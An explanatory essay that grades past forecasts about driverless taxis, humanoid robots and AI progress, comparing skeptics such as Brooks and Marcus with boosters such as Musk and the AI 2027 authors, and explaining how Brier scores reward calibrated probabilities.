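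Ford expected to bring self-driving technology to market in 2021. Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, recounts that Ford and Volkswagen instead shut down their joint venture, Argo, after spending $3.6 billion. At the 1939 World's Fair, General Motors promised self-driving cars for 1960. In November 2017, it told investors that it would launch a driverless taxi service in big cities in 2019. Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, with about 32 cars that ran late at night in good weather. GM was about three years late, operated at a very small scale, and then gave up.

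Even Waymo, which built a driverless service, overestimated how quickly it would grow. According to Understanding AI's *The death of self-driving cars is greatly exaggerated*, Waymo ordered 62,000 minivans in 2018 but had about 1,500 cars on the road seven years later.

### Brooks's predictions

Brooks thought the executives would miss all of their dates. On January 1, 2018, he published his own predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and space travel, and promised to review them every January until 2050. He dated them in three ways. "No earlier than" (NET) a year means the event will not happen before then, "by" (BY) a year means it will have happened by then, and "not in my lifetime" means not before 2050. A few predictions have both a NET and a BY date.

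| Prediction | Brooks's date | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with limits on places, weather and hours | NET 2021 | Cruise began charging for such rides in 2022 |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities | NET 2025 | Waymo was in five at the end of 2025 and passed ten in 2026 |
| Such taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | NET 2028 | Waymo was in 15 major cities in October |
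| Driverless taxis in a major US city with any pick-up and drop-off point | NET 2032 | Waymo offered something close to this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 |
| A major city bans parking and human drivers from a sizable area | NET 2027, BY 2031 | No city has done this |
| Electric cars reach 30% of US car sales | NET 2027 | Their share was below 8.5% in 2025 |

Brooks was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly. His date for ten cities was especially good, because the milestone came about a year later. He had also expected people to drive the same cars at other times, which has not happened. In August 2026 Brooks declared his 50-city prediction correct eighteen months early, reasoning that Waymo would end the year in ten cities and could not quintuple in 2027. Two months later Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Waymo's parent company, put that number at 15. Waymo would then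 have to slightly more than triple to reach 50, which is still unlikely but less so than quintupling.

Brooks was too optimistic about electric cars, although people had abused him on Twitter for pessimism when he made the prediction. In a section titled "What I Nearly Got Wrong", his January 2026 scorecard describes how he almost predicted in 2018 that Bitcoin's price would fall to $200. He left this out because he knew nothing about cryptocurrency pricing. That was sensible, but it means his score covers only the questions he chose to answer. He also admits in the scorecard that he was surprised by how many rockets SpaceX has launched, which he had made no prediction about.

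### Why "no earlier than" is hard to lose

A "no earlier than" (NET) prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date. Brooks marks it correct as soon as the year arrives without the event, and it stays correct if the event never happens. Of the 18 predictions in his self-driving table, 15 have a NET date and three are marked "not in my lifetime". Only the one about parking bans also has a date by which the event must happen.

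A pessimist who had answered "not before 2040" for all 18 would have been wrong on at most three: the first driverless taxis, the ten cities, and the taxis that go anywhere in a city. Brooks did better because the first two events came soon after the earliest dates he gave for them. A NET date is evidence of skill when the event happens soon after it, but it scores the same in a count of correct predictions if the event is still fifty years away.

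Some of his correct predictions also deserve little credit, as Brooks himself suspects. He had predicted that freeways would not have lanes reserved for driverless cars before 2021, and that garages where cars park themselves would not exist before 2023. Both predictions were correct, but he thinks engineers could have built these things and that nobody was trying. "Do I really deserve credit," he asked in 2022, for predicting that they wouldn't happen for a while?

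A fairer score would use probabilities. The Brier score is the squared difference between a forecaster's probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so a lower score is better. Suppose that in 2018 a skeptic gave a 5% chance to driverless taxis across San Francisco by the end of 2024 and a 10% chance to driverless taxis in ten cities by the end of 2025, while a booster gave 80% and 90%. The first event happened and the second didn't, so the skeptic's average score is 0.46 and the booster's is 0.43. A forecaster who gave 50% to both would have scored better than either, at 0.25.

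It would also help if someone other than the forecaster did the scoring. Hudson Labs (2026), which sells research software to investors, lists 151 predictions that Musk made about Tesla between February 2019 and May 2026. It records whether each came true by its deadline and when the event eventually happened, so readers can distinguish a forecast that came true six months late from one that was simply wrong.

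### Did Waymo's taxis count?

Brooks's largest error, if it is one, was predicting that no driverless taxi could pick people up and drop them off anywhere in a major city before 2032. In January 2025 he wrote that Waymo had a service that "looks and feels like this", eight years earlier than he had predicted. But he did not accept that he had been wrong, because remote staff help the cars. His scorecards now have a category called "hemming and hawing" for events that seem to have happened but depend on people the companies don't disclose.

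Brooks's definition of driverless has moved several times. In 2019 he wrote that it meant no human driver in the vehicle, "or even operating it remotely". After three Cruise rides in 2022, he called that service truly driverless. In November 2023 the *New York Times* reported how often Cruise's staff intervened, and Brooks (2024) withdrew the description and said he was embarrassed that the company had fooled him. By then he had taken almost forty rides in Cruise's cars and had built robots for decades, so an ordinary passenger would have been even less likely to notice the interventions.

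In August 2026 he relaxed the definition again to let services with remote helpers count toward his 50-city prediction, which he expected to win anyway. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 prediction, he would have to rely on its other condition, the free choice of pick-up and drop-off points. He has a case there, because after two dozen Waymo rides in 2025 he complained that the car chooses where to meet him and rarely stops right at his house. That differs from a human taxi, but the difference is small compared with the eight years. Even his 2019 wording doesn't exclude Waymo's remote assistants, who advise the car but don't operate it.

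Boosters can redefine success as well. In August 2022 Musk said he hoped to have self-driving in wide release in the United States by the end of the year. That November Tesla made its Full Self-Driving beta available to everyone in North America who had bought the package. A booster could therefore count the forecast as correct, though a skeptic could count it as wrong because the driver still had to supervise. CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) describes a debate over whether Tesla's system is "effectively" Level 4, in which one reader proposed "Level 2++". The SAE scale has no such level, and Tesla's customers still have to supervise their cars.

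### Musk's dates

In December 2015 Musk told Korosec (2015), in *Elon Musk Says Tesla Vehicles Will Drive Themselves in Two Years*, that Tesla was about two years from complete autonomy. These are some of his forecasts since then:

| Date | What Musk forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives from Los Angeles to New York without a touch by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
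| May 2017 | Drivers can sleep at the wheel in about two years | In December 2026 customers still have to watch the road |
| April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had none in 2020 and 1,958 on Texas's register in December 2026 |
| April 2019 | Cars without manual controls in about two years | Tesla began making the Cybercab in April 2026 |
| July 2020 | Basic functions of Level 5 complete in 2020 | Customers' cars are still at Level 2 |
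| July 2023 | Level 4 or 5 by the end of 2023 | Tesla missed the date |
| January 2025 | Paid unsupervised rides in Austin in June 2025 | Rides began in June with a safety monitor in each car, and some ran without one from January 2026 |
| June 2025 | A car drives itself from the factory to its buyer on June 28 | Tesla said that one did, over about 15 miles |
| July 2025 | Robotaxis for about half the US population by the end of 2025 | Tesla had taxis only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area |
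| January 2026 | Cybercab production starts in April | It did, very slowly |
| January 2026 | Service in dozens of major cities by the end of 2026 | In November Tesla had taxis with nobody aboard in eight metropolitan areas |

The two forecasts of April 2019 come from an event Tesla held to persuade investors. Dennin's *Tesla Autonomy Day* and Digital Trends reported them at the time. Musk also expected a robotaxi-ready Tesla to cost about $25,000 within three years.

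Musk has a poor record of predicting when Tesla would achieve autonomy in general, and a much better one on particular steps a few months away, such as starting a production line. An outsider can weigh the two kinds of prediction differently. Musk said in most years from 2015 to 2025 that full autonomy was a year or two away, so hearing it again in 2023 gave no reason to think it more likely to arrive in 2024 than in 2030, or to think it would never arrive. Someone who had decided that Musk was always wrong would have been surprised in June 2025, when the Austin service opened in the month he had named, and again about seven months later, when the monitors began to disappear.

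When investors sued over Musk's forecasts, Tesla's lawyers argued that such statements were corporate puffery, meaning optimism too vague for anyone to rely on. A federal judge dismissed the case in September 2024, though the investors were free to try again.

### Humanoid robots

The predictions about robots are more recent, and so far the skeptics have done better on them. Brooks wrote in 2018 that no laboratory would show a robot carrying a parcel from a vehicle into a house before 2025, and that no company would deploy one before 2028. In August 2026 he knew of no plausible demonstration. He also found no working robot that could help an old person out of bed, which he had predicted for no earlier than 2028. Musk expected Tesla to have useful humanoid robots working in its factories in 2025, but by his own account it missed that date.

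Brooks has an interest here, because his company, Robust.AI, sells wheeled warehouse robots and competes for the same investors' attention. He also has relevant experience from a previous company of his, which sold factories thousands of robots with a humanlike upper body. He says today's pitch for humanoids is close to the one on his own slides from 1998.

Some of the skeptics' new predictions will be hard to score. Brooks expects the dexterity of deployed robots to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he names no task that would prove him wrong. Marcus, in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, says that household humanoids will be "all demo and very little product", which leaves unclear whether 5,000 sales would count as "very little". By his own count, 16 of his 17 confident predictions for 2025 were right, but a forecaster who words predictions this loosely and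 then scores them himself will nearly always do well. The boosters have at least given a number. Brooks cites a chief executive who expects humanoids in 10% of American households by 2030, or about 13 million homes.

One skeptical claim is already out of date. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that the humanoid companies' robots had not demonstrated any practical work, but by November a humanoid was picking brackets for Mercedes-Benz. That is practical work, though it is a narrow job and very different from work in the messy homes he was mainly writing about.

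### After the service began

By the end of 2022 many people thought self-driving cars had failed. Ford and Volkswagen had closed Argo, and Brooks cited a Bloomberg article complaining that the industry had spent $100 billion and was going nowhere. Brooks himself judged Cruise to be "decades away from profitability". Understanding AI argued in 2023 that this pessimism was premature, noting that Cruise had driven two million driverless miles and planned to expand to Dallas and Houston. Within months Cruise had lost its California permits after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian, so the article was right about the industry but wrong about one of its main examples.

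Skeptics then made the opposite mistake. In January 2024, *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* in the Los Angeles Times said that authorities had ordered robotaxis off the streets and that the skeptics were "ultimately validated". California had ordered only one company off the streets. Waymo was still carrying passengers in San Francisco, and by October 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 paid rides a week.

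More recently, skeptics have been wrong about Tesla. In January 2026 Brooks wrote that apart from Waymo and the Amazon company Zoox, "No one else matters", and that Tesla was not on a path to a real service. He thought the Cybercab, Tesla's taxi without a steering wheel, was years from any realistic deployment and might never appear, but it began carrying the public in Austin eight months later. He had also listed six cities where Tesla had missed its promise to start service by the end of 2025. By July 2026 Tesla was running taxis with no staff aboard in three of them, Dallas, Houston and Miami.

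In his scorecard, Brooks put Tesla's planned Austin fleet at 60 cars. On December 4, 2026, Texas had 1,958 Tesla robotaxis registered, though registration means only that they are allowed to operate. In August, Brooks claimed that a human driver rode in or followed every gold-painted Tesla taxi. That was hard to reconcile with the service even then, because Tesla had begun removing its monitors in January.

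The boosters were wrong by between three years and more than nine, measured by when the promised thing arrived. GM started a tiny service three years late. Musk's forecast of robotaxis in 2020 was five years early for Tesla's first cars without a monitor, and the million cars he promised are still far away. In June 2016 he said that complete autonomy was less than two years off, which was nearly eight years early even for a limited taxi service. Audi's date passed nine years ago, and no carmaker has yet sold the car it described. Ford's date of 2021 was only a year early for a small driverless taxi service in an American city, but another company ran that service.

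The skeptics who expected delays were right until the first services worked. After that, they tended to treat each company's failure as a failure of the whole industry, and to base their predictions for the next year on the size of the current fleet. Brooks and Tesla still disagree about a prediction that any car owner will be able to check. Tesla said in October that customers will be able to add their own cars to its robotaxi fleet in 2027, a year later than Musk had "confidently" predicted. Brooks thinks privately owned cars are unlikely to double as robotaxis before 2050.

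## Predictions about language models and AI research: who was right

Forecasts about language models are easier to grade than most forecasts about cars. Since 2022, several hundred people have made predictions about AI with probabilities and deadlines. Many of those deadlines have passed, so an outsider can compare the accuracy of skeptics and boosters numerically.

### What the Brier score rewards

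The Brier score is the average squared gap between a forecaster's probabilities and the outcomes, so lower is better. It penalizes overconfidence. Suppose Ann and Ben forecast the same three events, and two of the three happen. Ann gave each event 90%, so her score is (0.01 + 0.01 + 0.81)/3, or 0.28. Ben gave each one 60%, so his is (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.36)/3, or 0.23. Ben did better, although Ann was more confident about the two events that happened. The best single probability for all three would have been 67%, the share that happened. On average, forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe, without exaggerating it to sound decisive.

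Brier scores, where lower is better, are comparable only if the questions are the same. Someone who predicts each day that the sun will rise will score close to 0, while an expert on harder questions may score 0.2 and know far more. Always answering 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.25, so a forecaster with a worse score would have done better by giving that answer every time.

### Forecasts before language models

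For most of AI's history nobody could calculate such scores, because forecasters gave a single date or none. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. Forecasters most often put it 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever year they were writing. Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like predictions that had already failed.

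The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, though people still cite it. In 2016 Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, traced the mistake to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed. The finding about 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that comparison.

Researchers' predictions were more accurate when they were asked about specific tasks. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* grades an older survey that asked AI experts when AI would reach milestones such as winning the World Series of Poker. The experts predicted six milestones too early and six too late, mostly by small margins. So AI researchers did not consistently underestimate progress in their field before the recent run of surprises.

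### The 2022 tournament

The psychologist Philip Tetlock made forecast grading a research field. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, recalls that in the 1980s Tetlock noticed highly credentialed analysts disagreeing fundamentally about the cold war, and wondered what the word "expert" meant. He began collecting and scoring dated forecasts, and in later tournaments he identified "superforecasters", people who consistently do well on many kinds of question.

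In 2022, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI and climate took part in a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores their forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have been settled. Four of the 38 were about AI. Three asked about scores on the benchmarks MATH and MMLU, which appear in many of the results tables published with new models, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. The fourth asked when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think did so in July 2025, with 35 points out of 42.

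| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| The MATH score that models reached | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The MMLU score that models reached | 7.2% | 25% |
| The QuALITY score that models reached | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average probability | 9.7% | 24.6% |
| Brier score, treating each as a yes-or-no question | 0.82 | 0.58 |

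Both groups did much worse than someone who answered 50% every time. The experts did better than the superforecasters, but even they gave each outcome less than a 50% chance. Four questions are a small sample, and they aren't independent, because one mistake about how quickly language models would improve would cause errors on all four.

Unlike their AI forecasts, both groups' forecasts about climate technology were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, compared with median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. In both fields, the experts were more optimistic about their own technology than the superforecasters were, which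 made the AI experts' forecasts more accurate and the climate experts' forecasts less accurate.

The two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions. Individually, the forecasters didn't beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it still didn't beat the trend rule. An outsider without time to study the forecasters can take the median of any published set of forecasts.

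The institute also found almost no correlation between how accurate people were and their views of the long-term risks. This limits Goldman's argument for track records, since a good record on next year's benchmarks may be weak evidence of who is right about 2050.

### The expert panel

The same institute now surveys a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (November 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven mathematical problems that each carry a $1 million prize. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations came ten months later, and Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

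On the question as asked, a 60% forecast has a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but that score doesn't depend on when the event happened. If the experts had spread their 60% evenly over fifteen years, they would have given about 4% to the first year, when the event happened, for a score of 0.92. It is better to ask forecasters for probabilities at several dates.

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd, who writes about AI and sits on the panel, had given a 7% chance of it happening by the end of 2027, and calls his forecast "woefully off". He had also expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, but they reached 40% a year early and 94% by September.

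The panel has since raised its expectations. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey taken between April 20 and May 11. Respondents forecast the time horizon, on METR's measure, that AI would reach at 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The figure then was 1.5 hours. The experts' median forecast was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' was 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR added Claude Mythos Preview at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

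The median expert also expected AI to reach 8 hours at 80% reliability by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. If the 80% horizon grew as quickly as METR's 50% horizon, which has been doubling about every 3.6 months, it would have gone from 3.1 hours to 8 in about five months.

Most of these errors come from extending the wrong trend. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days historically and 135 days in 2025. A 210-day doubling time means about 3-fold growth a year, and a 135-day doubling time means about 6.5-fold. METR's latest rate means 10-fold. Todd says that in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he made a forecast halfway between the two. That was a sensible hedge at the time, but the forecast turned out too low.

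Some of the panel's figures are predictions of what panelists will say, although they look like direct predictions about AI. In its first report, experts seemed to give a 23% chance to a scenario of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. Commenters on the announcement, *Introducing LEAP* (2025), objected that the panelists had instead been asked what share of their fellow panelists would say in 2030 that this scenario fitted best. The average answer was 23%, and the institute corrected the wording. Similarly, the 2026 survey's date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), 2050 for the median expert, is the year in which the experts expect most panelists to agree that AGI exists, assuming that this happens before 2100, which they gave an 80% chance.

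In February 2026 the institute published the panel's forecasts of when AI would beat superforecasters on its benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the summary made the superforecasters sound more bullish than they were. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it had a stake in the answer, but it pointed readers to the institute's full report, which anyone could check. By July the institute had announced that AI systems had probably caught up with skilled human forecasters. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), de Neufville withdrew his view from a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people. He has worked with a company that builds AI forecasters, but the leaderboards he cites are public.

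### Hinton, Caplan and Marcus

Individual pundits rarely give probabilities, so grading their predictions means reading their words closely. In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten.

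The ten years ended last month, and hospitals still compete to hire radiologists. The Mayo Clinic employed 55% more of them in 2025 than in 2016, according to the *New York Times*. Hinton told the paper that he had spoken too broadly and was thinking only of analyzing images. On that narrower claim he did fairly well. In January 2020 a team led by Google reported in *Nature* that its program had outperformed all six radiologists in a test of reading mammograms. But his advice was about whether to train as a radiologist, and radiologists also talk to other doctors, decide which scans to order and take responsibility for the result.

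Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, made the opposite mistake. ChatGPT had earned a D on the midterm for his labor economics course, and in January 2023 he bet the researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get an A on at least five of six of his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 came out that March and got an A on the same midterm. Caplan then tried it on a new exam, which it could not have seen in training, and it got another A. He lost the bet, after winning every public bet of his that had been settled before it. The bet was at even odds, so he must have thought he had at least a 50% chance of winning.

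Gary Marcus's record is mixed. In March 2024 he predicted that the year would bring seven to ten models at GPT-4's level, price wars, and no huge advance, which described 2024 well. But when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, forecast rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy", according to Todd. Schmidt's forecast came true within about a year.

Marcus has also offered bets with definite terms. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 at even odds that AI would fail most of five tests in 2029. The tests were to understand a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in a stranger's kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for someone who can't program, and turn any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Musk didn't accept. Claude's translation of a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean suggests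 that AI has passed the last test or soon will. Of the five, the kitchen test seems the one AI is most likely to fail.

In December 2024 Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about whether AI will manage eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Several of the ten, such as writing a Pulitzer-caliber book, are much harder than those he offered Musk. The loser gives money to charity, $20,000 if it is Brundage and $2,000 if it is Marcus, so Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. He may have accepted poor odds to make a point because the money goes to charity, but few pundits risk so much.

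### The moving dates of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) told a detailed story in which AI automates its own research and becomes superhuman during 2027. Many readers took 2027 as the date the authors expected. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their medians were somewhat later. A forecast can have both features. If someone gives 2027 a 20% chance, gives 2028 and 2029 15% each, and spreads the remaining 50% thinly over later years, 2027 is the most likely year but the median is the end of 2029.

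Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues have since moved their dates several times:

| When | Forecast |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2027 is the most likely year for AGI |
| Late 2025 | AI does research autonomously in the early 2030s, with superintelligence around 2034 |
| January 2026 | Kokotajlo's median for full automation of coding is late 2029 |
| April 2026 | That median moves to mid-2028 |
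| August 2026 | Kokotajlo gives even odds to an AI that replaces the best human AI researchers before 2029 |
| November 2026 | All of the update's authors think such an AI will probably arrive in 2027 |

The milestones differ from row to row, so the dates can't be compared exactly, but their direction is clear. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, Kokotajlo explains the move to later dates by saying that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". His team's own measurements supported this. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved the dates earlier, and opened with a reminder that the team had said it would revise "in both directions".

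Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, made the largest change. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given a probability of under 4% to an acceleration that large by November.

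When a measurement is this surprising, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose someone had trusted the August model completely, and thought METR had a 60% chance of reporting a speed-up like this if it was real and a 10% chance if it wasn't. METR's report would have raised their probability that the speed-up was real from 4% to only 20%. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had been wrong, and began looking for the reasons. That is defensible, since they knew the model's weaknesses, but METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3. At the bottom of that range, AI's share of the speed-up would be a factor of about 1.2, which Lifland and colleagues used for May in one of their calculations.

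Forecasters can reasonably change their predictions, but if they have taken all the evidence into account, nobody should be able to guess the direction of the next change. Musk kept pushing back his dates for self-driving cars, so a listener could have corrected for the pattern. In 2025 the AI 2027 team pushed its forecast back, but in 2026 it moved the forecast earlier three times in a row, which suggests that it was reacting too slowly this year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, makes this complaint about many forecasters, who he thinks "should have made a lot of these updates months ago". He also worries that some are now overreacting, and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

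Other forecasters changed their minds the same month. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. People don't enjoy admitting they were wrong, so these revisions are some evidence that the news was strong. But most of these forecasters were reacting to the same METR report, so their revisions are not independent evidence.

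### Thirty-two of the hundred best-known open problems

Mathematics offers the clearest test of the earlier doubts. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, published in early December 2026 by the LessWrong contributor djbinder, ranks open mathematical problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any year was four. The annualized rate is about 16 times that record.

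In the same count, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. This is also evidence against the fallback position that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which a computer can search for.

This is better evidence than a list of successes, because the author ranked the problems by a rule and counted the 68 unsolved ones. A critic could still check whether the ranking includes papers written after the solutions, since a famous solution brings a problem more mentions. Those later mentions could have moved some solved problems into the top 100, but they seem unlikely to explain a 16-fold increase.

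Two prominent complexity theorists, Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, disagree about how soon the best-known open problem in their field will be solved. Both believe that P ≠ NP, but only Aaronson thinks a proof is near. They know the obstacles better than almost anyone, and both saw the same results in November. Aaronson wrote afterwards "I now feel in my bones" that a proof isn't far off. Fortnow, in a December post called *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, sees no good approach and repeats an old prediction: "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine."

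Neither statement can be scored yet, because "not far" has no date and Fortnow's prediction runs until his death. Suppose Aaronson gave 50% to a computer-checked proof by the end of 2028 and Fortnow gave 5%. Aaronson's Brier score, where lower is better, would be 0.25 either way. Fortnow's would be 0.90 if a proof came and 0.0025 if it didn't. The doubters of 2024 and 2025 were wrong about many other open problems, which is a reason to shift toward Aaronson's view. However, the 68 problems still unsolved are probably harder on average than the 32 that have been solved.

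### Physical things and measurable tasks

Several cases suggest, but don't establish, that skeptics are right about machines in the physical world and boosters are right about tasks on a computer. Forecasters in the 2022 tournament were too pessimistic about benchmarks and too optimistic about carbon capture. Early driverless car projects ran late. AI learned to read medical scans, as Hinton forecast, but it has not made radiologists redundant.

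There are counterexamples on the digital side, where some optimistic predictions were wrong. In 2025 Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments that models might manage eight-hour software tasks by August, but they were still far from it then. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* cites Musk's failed forecast that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. On the physical side, skeptics such as Brooks were too pessimistic about Waymo's service in San Francisco and Tesla's robotaxis.

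Results are mixed for digital forecasts that depend on people and organizations as well as on software. Todd notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an October report by Ars Technica that coding agents had led programmers to produce more code but not more finished software. But AI companies' revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected. They forecast that OpenAI and Anthropic would have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

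More precisely, forecasters have underestimated AI most on tasks where a program can check the answer. Developers can train a model on such tasks millions of times and measure every improvement, which they can't do with running a kitchen or a hospital department. This explains why mathematics and coding benchmarks produced the largest surprises, and it gives outsiders reason to expect fewer in law or management. The surprise in forecasting also fits, because forecasting questions eventually have definite answers.

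When company leaders say something will happen in six months, Todd suggests expecting it in 6 to 18. This describes short forecasts fairly well. In January 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things. If a three-year forecast stretched by the same factor, that could happen as late as the start of 2034, so the rule isn't much help with the claims people argue about most.

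### Which predictions people remember

All these comparisons depend on which predictions are selected. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September and counted one hit, the olympiad gold. Its four misses were Hinton on radiologists, Amodei on AI writing 90% of code, Musk on AI smarter than any human, and Sam Altman of OpenAI on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025. That is a hit rate of 20%, but the site logs what it calls "the loudest public predictions", and all five were optimistic. A list of the loudest doubts might include Caplan's bet and Marcus's "pure fantasy", and would probably have a similarly low hit rate.

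Selectively remembering successful predictions also distorts the picture. Suppose 200 commentators each make a bold prediction with a 5% chance of coming true. About ten will be right by luck, and reporters will interview those ten about what happens next. Schmidt may have understood something about mathematics that others missed, but one correct forecast isn't enough to distinguish him from a lucky commentator. Forecasters who grade themselves also don't choose their questions at random. Todd made his five formal forecasts on a panel that answered questions written by someone else, so his admission is more useful than most self-assessments.

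The 2022 tournament avoids this problem because its questions and probabilities were fixed in advance. The next group of questions can be scored in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has said so, superforecasters will score 0.98 and experts 0.83. If he hasn't, both will score very close to 0.
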